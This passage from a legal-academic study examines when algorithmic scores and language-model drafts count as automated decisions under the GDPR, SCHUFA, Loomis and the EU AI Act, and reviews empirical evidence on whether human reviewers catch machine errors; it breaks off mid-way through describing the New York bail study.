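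The service planned to require advisers to use the model from January 2021, while leaving them the final say. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited this unless the service could show a proper legal basis by that date. The authority argued that only internal guidelines protected the advisers' final say, and that with shorter interviews they might routinely adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December. It reasoned that advisers made the decisions, and that any failure to follow the guidelines was a separate matter from whether the system was lawful.

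Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) waited for the SCHUFA ruling and, two weeks after it, set this judgment aside in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). The advisers' final say did not settle the question, because the banks in SCHUFA had the final say too. Training and instructions might show that a jobseeker's group did not depend on the score alone, but the score could still have been decisive. The lower court had not established what else the advisers considered or how much it counted, so it had to hear the case again.

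The judges wrote that the AMAS score would be an automated decision if it largely determined the group, but that they could not tell whether it did. If it did, the service would have needed a legal provision authorising the automation, and they saw none in the employment service statute. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) describes the judgment less cautiously, as classifying AMAS as an automated decision.

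The judges also applied SCHUFA to a situation that it fits imperfectly. The Court of Justice had stressed that three parties were involved and that the one with the information was not the one refusing the loan. The employment service both calculated the score and used it, so a jobseeker could have asked a single body for an explanation. But the Austrian argument does not need a third party. If formally separating the calculation from the decision were enough, any authority could escape Article 22 by placing an employee after the software.

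In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for the employment service, this time making findings about how advisers were to work. Advisers assessed jobseekers only after a personal interview. They had learned to look for what the model left out, and they could depart from its result and sometimes had to. The software could not overwrite their corrections. In each regional office somebody checked whether doubtful scores were plausible, and managers could see how often advisers changed scores. The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the data protection authority could still bring an extraordinary one.

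These findings are a useful list of precautions, but they are not strong evidence of how advisers behave. The service had run a pilot but never introduced the compulsory version, so the court was largely predicting advisers' conduct from guidelines and controls. The interview is also weaker evidence than it seems because, according to the 2023 judgment, the score was meant to be the starting point for adviser and jobseeker to assess the person's prospects together. An adviser could therefore hold every interview and still begin with the label "low" in mind.

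The victory had little practical effect. The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool* reports that the service had to delete everything in the autumn of 2020, at a loss of about 2.5 million euros. The service's head said it would not revive the model, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression calculations.

### Evidence of a token human

Evidence such as timestamps can settle whether a person took part. PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful* recounts that an Austrian electricity supplier sent a new customer a welcome message at 13:29 and a refusal on credit grounds at 13:30. The two timestamps made the case easy for the data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), which applied SCHUFA in deciding the customer's complaint against both the supplier and the credit agency.

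In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom the ride-hailing company Uber had shut out of its app on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown this review to be much more than symbolic. Biber, who examines the Amsterdam rulings together with SCHUFA, concludes that such systems need meaningful human participation because they are partly social and partly technical. The Amsterdam approach helps the people affected because the organisation, which holds the records, is expected to show what its staff did.

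Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) has since limited the reach of SCHUFA. A man wanted a credit agency to explain a score that a mail-order company had requested in 2019. The data protection authority ordered the agency to do so, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the order because such scores were generally decisive for the agency's customers. The Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside in June. It required a specific, identified decision about the person in which the score played a decisive part, not just the possibility of one. Someone refused a benefit by an authority can point to the refusal, but still has to find out how much the score counted.

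### Loomis and the sentence that could stand without the score

American judges had dealt with a similar question in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to prison. Loomis objected that he could not test the program's accuracy because the company kept the formula secret, and that he was being judged by the behaviour of groups.

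In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS risk score but may not treat it as determinative when deciding whether to imprison someone or for how long. They must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports with COMPAS scores must also carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The trial judge had said the sentence would have been the same without the scores. The chief justice wrote in a separate opinion that a court may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

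Under *Loomis*, the test is whether the outcome can be justified without the score, while under SCHUFA it is how far the score guided the person deciding. Suppose a judge hesitates between probation and prison, reads "high risk", chooses prison, and cites the gravity of the offence and the defendant's record. The sentence passes the *Loomis* test because those reasons support it independently, even though the score led her to choose prison. The test is easy to meet because a judge can cite the offence and the record in nearly every case. However, an appeal court can apply it by reading the judgment, whereas no court can measure how much a score influenced a judge.

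### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intends, so the answer does not depend on how an office uses it. Article 6(3) lifts high-risk status from a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm, in particular because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The provider must also show that the system is intended for one of four things:

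- to perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- to improve the result of a finished human activity, such as the style of a letter that an official has written;
- to detect patterns in earlier decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- to prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating the file.

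A system that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever of these it does. The employment service's model would have counted as a profiling system under this rule, however much training its advisers received.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies, though they must document their reasoning. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 are meant to prevent them from applying the exemptions too generously. According to Cuatrecasas's summary, the guidelines require a narrow reading of the four conditions because they are exceptions. The draft also treats several systems as one if together they materially influence a decision, so a provider could not qualify for an exemption by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. As with software for judges, human involvement does not affect the classification, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. The Act requires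 human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas Article 22 does not apply if a human really makes the decision.

### One housing application under five designs

A warehouse worker with two children applies for emergency housing aid because her landlord has ended the lease. The statute says the office may help residents who are about to lose their home and cannot find a solution themselves. Her bank statement shows 3,000 euros, but according to a letter on page 40 of the file, the money is her brother's and is for their mother's funeral. An official who believes the money is hers will probably refuse, but will probably help after reading the letter. The preamble to the AI Act names housing assistance among the essential benefits, so a system that evaluates her eligibility clearly falls within an area the Act lists.

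The office could use software in five ways. A search tool finds documents in the file and earlier decisions on request. A summary condenses the file to a page. A risk score estimates how likely she is to become homeless within a month if the office does nothing. In the fourth, a language model proposes a refusal and writes the reasons, and an official signs. In the fifth, the software refuses by itself and the applicant can appeal to an official. The table applies four legal tests to each. *Loomis* binds only Wisconsin's courts in sentencing, so its column applies the test by analogy.

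| Design | Automated decision under Article 22? | High-risk under the AI Act? | Barred by Germany's section 35a? | Acceptable under *Loomis*? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search tool | No | No | No | Yes |
| Summary | Only if it evaluates her and the official largely follows it | Yes if it evaluates her, otherwise probably not | No | Yes, if the official weighs the case herself |
| Risk score | If the official draws strongly on it | Always | No | If other reasons support the refusal |
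| Drafted refusal | If the official draws strongly on it | Yes | Probably not | On paper, nearly always |
| Automatic refusal with appeal | Yes | Yes, unless it only applies fixed rules | Yes | No |

The search tool raises little concern under any test. A search for "savings" may mislead an official by finding the bank statement and missing the letter, but she knows that she has seen only part of the file.

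The summary is more dangerous than its legal treatment suggests. If it reads "3,000 euros in the bank" and leaves out the letter, it may determine the outcome as surely as a bad score would. Yet a summary that only condenses documents does not evaluate anyone, so it is hard to call it a decision even on the Court of Justice's broad reading, and its provider can plausibly claim that it only prepares an assessment. If the summary ends with a sentence such as "the applicant has sufficient means", however, it evaluates her economic situation, so the system is profiling her. The system is then always high-risk, and Article 22 applies if the official largely follows the sentence. Adding that sentence changes the system's legal category, but the harm in both versions comes from leaving out the letter.

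How the law treats the risk score depends on whether a test looks at the system or at its use. The score is high-risk under the AI Act even if every official ignores it. Under Article 22 it counts as a decision only in an office where officials mostly follow it, so two towns could buy the same product and only one would need an authorising law. Germany's Section 35a applies in neither town, because an official issues the ruling. An office could therefore avoid Section 35a by having an official issue the ruling, and still break EU law.

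The laws differ most on the automatic refusal. Germany forbids it because the statute gives the office a choice. Italy's AI law also forbids it if the software is an AI system. A simple program that refuses anyone with more than 2,500 euros is probably outside both the Italian law and the AI Act, even though it could never read the letter. Section 35a and Article 22 would still apply to it.

An Austrian office may be able to use such a program once section 18a is in force, if the competent authority names housing aid in an ordinance. The 2023 judgment partly supports this, because the judges accepted that the legal basis for an automated decision need not be an act of parliament, as long as it is clear, precise and foreseeable. In *No human required*, the digital rights group epicenter.works objected to the draft on constitutional grounds, arguing that parliament should settle which proceedings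 qualify and that the draft divided that choice among federal ministers, state governments and other authorities. Zußner (2026), in *Austria*, infers from the constitution's rules on officials' responsibility and their duty to follow instructions that human beings must exercise administrative powers, at least in principle.

The right to appeal does not change the answer under Article 22. It is one of the safeguards that make an automated decision lawful, and it applies only after the decision. Even though Austrian law cancels an automated ruling as soon as this applicant objects, she still has no aid until an official decides, and she may have to leave her flat before then.

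### Four facts about how an office works

Legal definitions fit such cases badly. The article *When is a decision automated* attributes this to their focus on systems that replace officials, when many real systems assist them, and proposes a taxonomy to help identify the fundamental rights at stake. A judge classifying a single refusal also needs facts about the office, and the rulings and examples above point to four such facts.

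Whether the official sees the evidence matters most. The warehouse worker's case depends on one letter, and an official who has not read it cannot correct a system that overlooked it, whatever powers she has. Interviews can also provide evidence, as when Austrian advisers could learn about debts or a housing problem that the model did not take into account. Offices can check fairly easily whether officials looked at the documents, since most file systems record which ones a user has opened and for how long.

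Officials need both the authority to depart from a system's recommendation and the time to use it. The Federal Administrative Court gave weight to the Austrian advisers' power to depart from the score, but the data protection authority had asked whether shorter interviews would leave them able to use it. A department head who approves two hundred drafts in four hours has little more than a minute for each. Formal authority will also count for little if a manager questions only the officials who override the software.

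It also matters whether the official forms a view before she sees the output. Colombia's Constitutional Court relied on this order of events when it excused the judge who had consulted ChatGPT, but its evidence was mainly the judge's own account. An office can create better evidence by withholding the score until the official has recorded a provisional view. If she then changes her mind, the record shows what changed it. This takes longer than starting with the score, and it removes some of the benefit if the office bought the system to look less closely at easy cases.

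The last fact is whether officials ever depart from the output. The override rate is the most tempting measure because it is a single number, and the Austrian employment service planned to monitor it. Researchers have measured override rates in several settings, but a court needs the rate for the office in question. Even that rate is ambiguous, because officials who accept 99 per cent of the outputs may be careless, or the system may be good. The rate is more informative when an auditor looks only at files that contain something the system could not weigh, such as the brother's letter. If officials followed the output in those files as well, the system was probably deciding.

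None of the four is enough alone. An official might have an hour to read the whole file and still follow the score every time because she trusts it more than her own judgment. Under the SCHUFA standard, the score would arguably be the decision. That seems harsh on a conscientious official. The better reading is probably that a person draws strongly on a score when she makes no assessment of her own, or would not have followed it over the score, though the Court of Justice has not said so.

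### When the machine also writes the reasons

An official who receives a score still has to connect it to the statute and explain the outcome, and in doing so she may notice that the explanation does not work. For example, when she starts to write "the applicant can use her savings", she might go back to the bank statement to see where the savings came from. A language model that drafts the refusal makes the connection and writes the explanation for her. It can also quote the right article of the statute and answer the applicant's points, so the text reads as though somebody had thought about the case.

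Drafting models weaken the legal tests that rely on reasons. *Loomis* requires grounds that support the outcome independently of the score, and a model can produce such grounds for almost any outcome within seconds. In most countries, courts review a decision by comparing the stated reasons with the file. This worked tolerably when someone had to study the file to write plausible reasons. A well-reasoned refusal used to be some evidence that an official had considered the application, but it no longer is when the office uses a drafting model.

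The SCHUFA ruling should cover drafts even though it concerned a score. A draft contains the outcome itself, whereas a bank still had to turn SCHUFA's score into a refusal. The model also evaluates the applicant's economic situation when it writes that she can pay for a new flat, so the processing is profiling. In practice, it is hard to prove that an official relied on the draft, because the office can say that she agreed with it after reading the file, and the signed letter looks the same either way. Under Galicia's validation rule, the signature may settle the matter in the office's favour.

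In its submission on the Austrian bill, epicenter.works treats invented facts, poor traceability and systematic bias as inherent in language models. An official can find an invented fact by comparing a model's draft with the file, but to find an omission she has to read the file without relying on the draft, which is the work the draft was meant to save. Newer models invent and overlook less, but this makes it harder for an official to keep reading carefully.

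Disagreeing with a draft also takes more effort than disagreeing with a score. An official who departs from a score only has to choose another outcome, but to depart from a draft she has to reject several pages of finished prose and start again. An office could ask the model for two drafts, one granting the aid and one refusing it. This recreates the problem in Huergo Lora's example of a court with two templates, where nobody explains the choice between them. But two persuasive drafts at least make it obvious that the prose cannot settle the case, so the official has to look at the point on which they differ, which here is whose money it is.

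A better remedy is to reverse the order, so that the official decides before the system drafts the letter. She reads the file and writes two or three lines giving the outcome and her grounds, and the system then produces the letter. The model improves only the presentation of a decision she has already made. If the office uses a product intended only for that purpose, the provider could claim the exemption for improving the result of a completed human activity, as long as the product does not profile the applicant. This is a legitimate way to save time, because writing up a decision often takes longer than reaching it.

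If the official records her view first, the model can also check it. Suppose she notes "refuse, 3,000 euros in savings". A model with access to the file could point out that, according to the letter on page 40, the money belongs to the brother, and she could look again. Such a system would be high-risk under the AI Act because it evaluates the applicant's means, although it is probably more useful to the applicant than the summary that might escape the Act's high-risk duties.

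Two weaknesses remain. An official in a hurry can write the same note for every file, and the office would learn this only by reading the notes. The model may also turn two lines into three pages by adding grounds the official never had. If the applicant goes to court, the judges will then examine arguments that played no part in her decision to refuse the aid. The office could instruct the model to develop only the grounds in the note, and require the official to delete any sentence she could not defend to the applicant.

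## Whether human reviewers correct the machine

Telling the official to delete whatever she could not defend helps the warehouse worker only if the official reads the draft closely enough to find those passages. Any rule that gives a person the final say likewise protects people only if that person notices the machine's errors and departs from the output rather than signing it unchanged.

Researchers have studied this question using records from real offices and experiments. The records show how often officials change an output, but rarely whether they were right to change it. In experiments, the researchers know the correct answer, but many participants are laypeople and their choices don't affect real cases.

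### Override rates in Spain and Poland

Since 2007, Spanish police have used a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire with her answers, and a formula estimates the risk that the man will attack her again, on a five-level scale. She is entitled to police protection if her risk is rated "medium" or higher. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, officers occasionally make discreet checks on women at the lowest levels and give those at the highest an alarm button.

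Critics often say that officers leave VioGén's risk level unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) argues that officers are handing the decision to the system. Eticas had no access to the system's code or data, so it took the figure from a 2014 study, which makes the figure at least twelve years old. At one point the audit also changes it to 95 per cent of officers, which is a different claim, since a few officers could account for most of the changes. The Spanish government could clear this up, but as The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reported, it had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused an outside audit.

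The rules also limit what the figure can show. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, officers may raise the level but not lower it. The 95 per cent therefore includes every case where an officer thought the level was too high. An officer can also influence the result earlier by how she records the woman's answers, and that would not count as an override.

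In Poland the rate was lower still, at less than one case in a hundred. From 2014 to 2019, job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles after a computer-based interview. The profile determined what help they could get, though staff could change it. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studies the internet and society, the three profiles held 2, 65 and 33 per cent of people. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found that the system shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon, which collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials, called for one.

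Polish staff may have left the computer's profiles unchanged for reasons other than trust. HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, so a clerk who thought a profile was wrong might have left it alone because changing it was too much trouble. The jobseeker got the same result either way, but the remedy would be different, since training staff to be sceptical does not change a rule that discourages them from acting on their doubts.

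### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

Officials may also change very little because the output is usually right. Suppose a system decides 1,000 housing applications, each of which should end in either aid or refusal, and gets 100 of them wrong. Three officials review all 1,000:

| Official | Outcomes changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Wrong decisions at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
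| Finds every error | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes outcomes at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Never changes anything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The first two officials override the system at the same rate, yet one corrects every error and the other does more harm than the official who signs everything. A court or an auditor therefore needs to know what share of the system's errors officials correct and what share of its correct outputs they wrongly change.

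The share of correct outputs that officials wrongly change matters more as systems improve. If the system gets only 10 of the 1,000 applications wrong, an official who corrects half of those errors but spoils one correct output in a hundred leaves about 15 wrong decisions instead of 10. Defenders of human review usually worry about officials who follow the machine too readily, but officials who override a very accurate system too readily can do more damage.

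The same problem affects the figures for RisCanvi, which estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. According to Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the prisoners it rates as high-risk reoffend. But "high-risk" need not mean "more likely than not to reoffend". If 3 per cent of the other prisoners reoffended, the label would still be informative. The bigger problem may be that, as Agudo and colleagues point out, officials do not see the 18 per cent figure when they use the system, so they cannot know how few of the prisoners rated high-risk reoffend.

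Testing whether officials catch errors requires knowing where the errors are. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child protection hotline use a score for the risk to the child to help decide which calls to investigate. For a time, a software fault caused the system to display wrong scores for some calls, which made such a test possible. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Gupta (2020) summarises their study in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*.

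This is some of the best field evidence that review can work, and it concerns decisions much like those in the care case. The staff had also spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records. An official who sees only a one-page summary has no comparable information for checking the machine's answer.

### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

The experiments suggest that reviewers follow machines selectively. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands in which participants made a decision about teachers after seeing a prediction of their performance that other evidence contradicted. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, had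 the same result, but participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, with no significant difference between the algorithm's advice and the expert's.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants, and the stereotype effect did not appear. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which was in the news at the time. The tax authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, partly with the help of an algorithm. If this explanation is right, officials can learn to resist the bias, though perhaps only while a scandal is recent. Civil servants may also be more careful than the public.

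None of the three experiments found automation bias, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured it by comparing how readily participants followed an algorithm and a human expert. Participants may have trusted both too much. It makes little difference to the plumber whether the official who wrongly refused him would have followed a colleague just as readily.

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found a similar pattern among Dutch police officers using a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations had no effect on their trust. The officer's final say is therefore a safeguard when the system is wrong and the officer's intuition is right, but not when the intuition is prejudiced and the system is fair.

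The European Commission's research centre tested this on a larger scale. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game that measured trustworthiness. They then trained models to predict who had done well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version left both out.

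Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose between pairs of these people as if hiring them or lending them money. A third decided alone, a third had the fair version, and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made little difference, since the professionals followed the generic version as often as the fair one. Without AI they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair version removed the preference for women, and the generic version reversed it. Yet they followed neither version closely. Even when the AI graded one candidate two steps above the other, they chose that candidate only about 55 per cent of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias.

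So reviewers can disregard a system most of the time and still absorb its bias. The AI Act's duty on oversight mentions the risk of over-reliance but not this tendency to disregard the system. The experiment has limits, since the professionals were predicting skill at sums for a few euros, but the follow-up interviews suggest that real workplaces could be worse. The thirteen professionals interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. In its summary of the study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

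### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges deciding real cases depart from a machine's recommendations more often than the Spanish and Polish figures suggest. In the early 2000s, courts in Virginia began to use a risk score when sentencing people for non-violent offences, to keep those with low scores out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares defendants just below the cut-off with otherwise similar defendants just above it. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter. The score influenced judges, but fewer than half of the defendants it recommended for an alternative to prison received one, and judges seemed to use it less over time.

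Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Part of the reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants, who have high risk scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime. The score measured only risk, but judges also considered blame, and they have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because a nineteen-year-old is less to blame than a man of forty. In the later version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for the young.

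This supports those who want a person to decide, because the judges were pursuing a lawful aim that the tool ignored. But the same freedom allowed unequal treatment. In the courts that responded most to the score, racial disparities grew, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges treated them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations to be lenient more often for black defendants than for similar white ones.

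Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail decisions made with and without an algorithmic recommendation. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent. Albright argues that the recommendation leaves judges with less to fear from a mistake, because they can point to it if the defendant commits another crime.

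An official who signs a drafted refusal has the same protection. If she grants the plumber's request against the recommendation and he turns out to have hidden savings, she alone is responsible for the mistake, whereas a wrongful refusal may never be discovered. She could fully understand automation bias and still sign, because following the machine is safer for her.

### Reviewing text from a language model

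Most of this research used scores, grades or one-line recommendations, but an official in 2026 may receive several pages of argument. There is little published research on officials who review drafted rulings, though two experiments with language models are relevant.

In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had steered towards one side. These participants argued for that side more often, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also shifted towards it. An official who starts from a draft refusal could likewise come to agree with it while editing, and would then honestly say that the decision was her own.

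In the other experiment, which Ihsan Qazi and colleagues carried out in Pakistan in 2025, 44 doctors who had taken a course in using AI diagnosed written cases with the help of a language model's answers. The researchers planted errors in three of the six answers given to half the doctors, who scored about 14 percentage points lower than the rest.

The sample was small and the errors were deliberate, so the exact figure matters less than the fact that training had not made these doctors immune. An official using a current model would meet errors in far fewer than half of cases. That is good for applicants on the whole, but it probably makes each remaining error harder to catch, because she has little reason to expect one.

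### Green's argument against oversight rules

Evidence of this kind led Ben Green, now a professor at the University of Michigan, to reject human oversight as the main safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask of them. He concluded that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial tools, because everyone can point to the person who is supposed to catch the mistakes.

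One of Green's examples is the *Loomis* case, in which the court allowed the use of a secret risk score on the assurance that the judge makes the decision. If judges cannot discount such a score correctly, the assurance does not protect the defendant, but it does help the company that sells the score. Green also thinks the rate at which people override a system is a misleading measure of oversight, because they often override correct outputs and accept wrong ones.

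He would shift the burden from the individual official to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show with evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the justification.

Green's proposal resembles Ponce Solé's demand for a statute, but it applies to assisted decisions as well as automated ones. For example, a department would have to show that its social workers notice when a child's risk score is wrong before they could consult such scores.

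His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is too broad if it covers every office, since, as he acknowledges, the hotline staff in Pennsylvania noticed many wrong scores. His second point does not depend on that claim, because even a fairly good reviewer misses some errors, and the rule that she must review then makes those errors look like hers. Agudo and colleagues likewise complain that people praise the algorithm when the result is right and blame the human when it is wrong.

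Advance justification can also become a formality if agencies assess their own systems, as Canadian departments do. Green's proposal improves on this only if someone outside the agency checks the evidence, and if the evidence comes from tests with the officials who will use the system.

### Designs that improve review

Agudo and colleagues tested the simple change of letting people judge before they see the machine's answer. They gave 150 people in Spain three criminal cases with witness statements and an assessment from a supposed AI system, which was wrong in the last case. Half the participants saw the assessment first, as officials usually do, and half judged first. In the last case, 66.2 per cent of those who judged first were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the assessment first.

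The advantage did not last once the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2 per cent then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34.2 per cent in the other group. Just 25 of the 150 people adopted the machine's answer. Most of the others who answered wrongly chose a "medium" probability of guilt, so the wrong assessment had made them doubt the evidence without persuading them. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases with clearer evidence, again found that wrong assessments reduced final accuracy to about the same level in both groups.

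This weakens the case for simply having officials record a provisional view before they see the score. The record is still useful as evidence, but it does not stop them from changing a right answer to a wrong one. Agudo and colleagues therefore suggest that the person should decide, the AI should give a second opinion, and another person or a committee should settle any disagreement. They did not test this arrangement. It would add little work where the official and the AI usually agree, since the third party would see only the files they disagree on. It would not catch errors that the official and the AI share.

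They also cite experiments with better results. When Green and Yiling Chen had people predict whether defendants would miss their court date or be arrested before trial, those who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. In a study by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, participants who had to answer first were less likely to follow wrong advice about the carbohydrates in a meal, though some still did. The participants in these experiments and in Agudo's were not officials who process forty files a day, so the size of the benefit in a real office is unknown.

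Warnings also seem to help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting, in which people who had been warned about AI errors adopted less of the system's bias. The professionals in the Commission's study were warned about discrimination but still followed the biased system. This may be because a warning works when people can see how to act on it. In the medical experiments they could look at the case again, whereas a recruiter who learns that a grade depends partly on gender still has to guess how much to correct it.

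Explanations of how the system works have helped less than lawmakers seem to expect. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust, and *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even with an explanation and repeated practice.

Offices can also change how hard it is for an official to disagree with the machine. In Catalonia a second official must validate any change to a RisCanvi rating, but not a decision to keep it. This may prevent careless changes, but it also gives busy officials a reason to agree. An office could check a random sample of both kinds of decision, so that officials have as much reason to think about agreeing as about disagreeing. They also need enough time. Eticas cites research suggesting that Spanish police question VioGén less when their workload grows.

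Testing the reviewers is probably the most useful measure, and the researchers in The Parliament Magazine want the law to require it. Airports already do something similar, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice. The housing office could add a few invented files to each official's queue every month. Some drafts would overlook something decisive, such as the letter about the funeral money, and others would be right but look odd. The office would then know how often officials correct wrong drafts and how often they wrongly change correct ones, which an override rate doesn't show. For open terms like "hardship", it would first have to agree on the right answers, for instance by having experienced officials decide the test files together without any draft.

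Officials may dislike such tests, and if an office used them to punish individuals, its staff would soon read only for traps. The results are better used to judge the review arrangement. If ten conscientious officials with twelve minutes a file all miss the letter, the fault lies with the time allowed or the design of the screen.

### A reservation that only needs a signature

These results count against any rule that a signature can satisfy, such as the validation of AI drafts under Galician law. A signature shows that somebody had the power to refuse the output, but not that she looked for errors or would have recognised one. The experiments suggest that even people who reached the right answer on their own may abandon it when the machine contradicts them. A legislature that reserves hardship decisions to officials, but lets them sign drafts without any test of their review, has not ensured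 that a person considers the plumber's illness.

The signature can even leave him worse off than openly automated refusal would. If software refuses his request and the authority tells him so, he knows that no person has read his file and, under a rule like Austria's, he can object and have an official decide. If an official has signed the same refusal, he will assume that she weighed his illness, and an appeal body may defer to a judgement that nobody made. When an authority can quickly reverse a decision, an openly automatic ruling that is easy to object to may therefore protect people better than a decision that is human only in name.

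In the care case, where an objection would come too late, the evidence favours having the social worker investigate and decide first, with the machine as a second reader and a colleague to settle disagreements. This would take more staff time than signing the machine's drafts, and a department that bought the system to save that time will resist it.

Some defenders of the reservation would reply that catching errors was never its main purpose. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, lists accountability and empathy as purposes of human oversight alongside the correction of bias. Gallone's argument from dignity also does not require the official to be more accurate than the software. But these purposes, too, depend on what the official does before signing. If the official spends only a minute on the file, the parents have someone to blame for the decision, but nobody has judged whether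 they are fit to raise their daughter.

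## How human and automated decisions compare in accuracy, consistency and acceptance

Having an official decide before seeing the machine's answer helps people only if the official decides well. Researchers can rarely measure this directly, because most discretionary questions have no known right answer. They can check whether officials agree with one another and, where the law requires a prediction, compare it with what happened later.

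### Asylum judges in the same building

Asylum decisions show how far officials can differ. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analysed about 400,000 American decisions, some 140,000 of them by immigration judges. One Miami judge granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 per cent. Courts assign such cases more or less at random, so differences between the applicants could explain little of the gap. At least one of the two judges must have been wrong very often, although the figures do not show which.

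If a single model decided every case, the outcome would no longer depend on which judge an applicant gets. A model trained on past decisions would probably apply a standard somewhere between those of the two judges, and that standard could still be wrong. The error would then affect applicants everywhere, whereas today some of them reach a judge who gets it right. Consistency is worth having, but it does not guarantee fewer mistakes.

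Critics of human judgement also sometimes rely on weaker evidence. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues reported that Israeli parole judges granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the case order was not random, because prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come last. The drop in approvals may therefore have had little to do with hunger.

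### Bail in New York

The best-known comparison of accuracy is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2018. New York law required judges to base pretrial release decisions only on whether the defendant would return to court. The study used the records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 to train a machine-learning model to predict who would miss a court date.

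The difficulty was that a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so the records contain outcomes only for people whom a judge released. Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by using the fact that lenient and strict judges received similar cases. They proceeded as follows:

1. They took the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released.
2. They let the model pick the riskiest of these for jail until its jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges.
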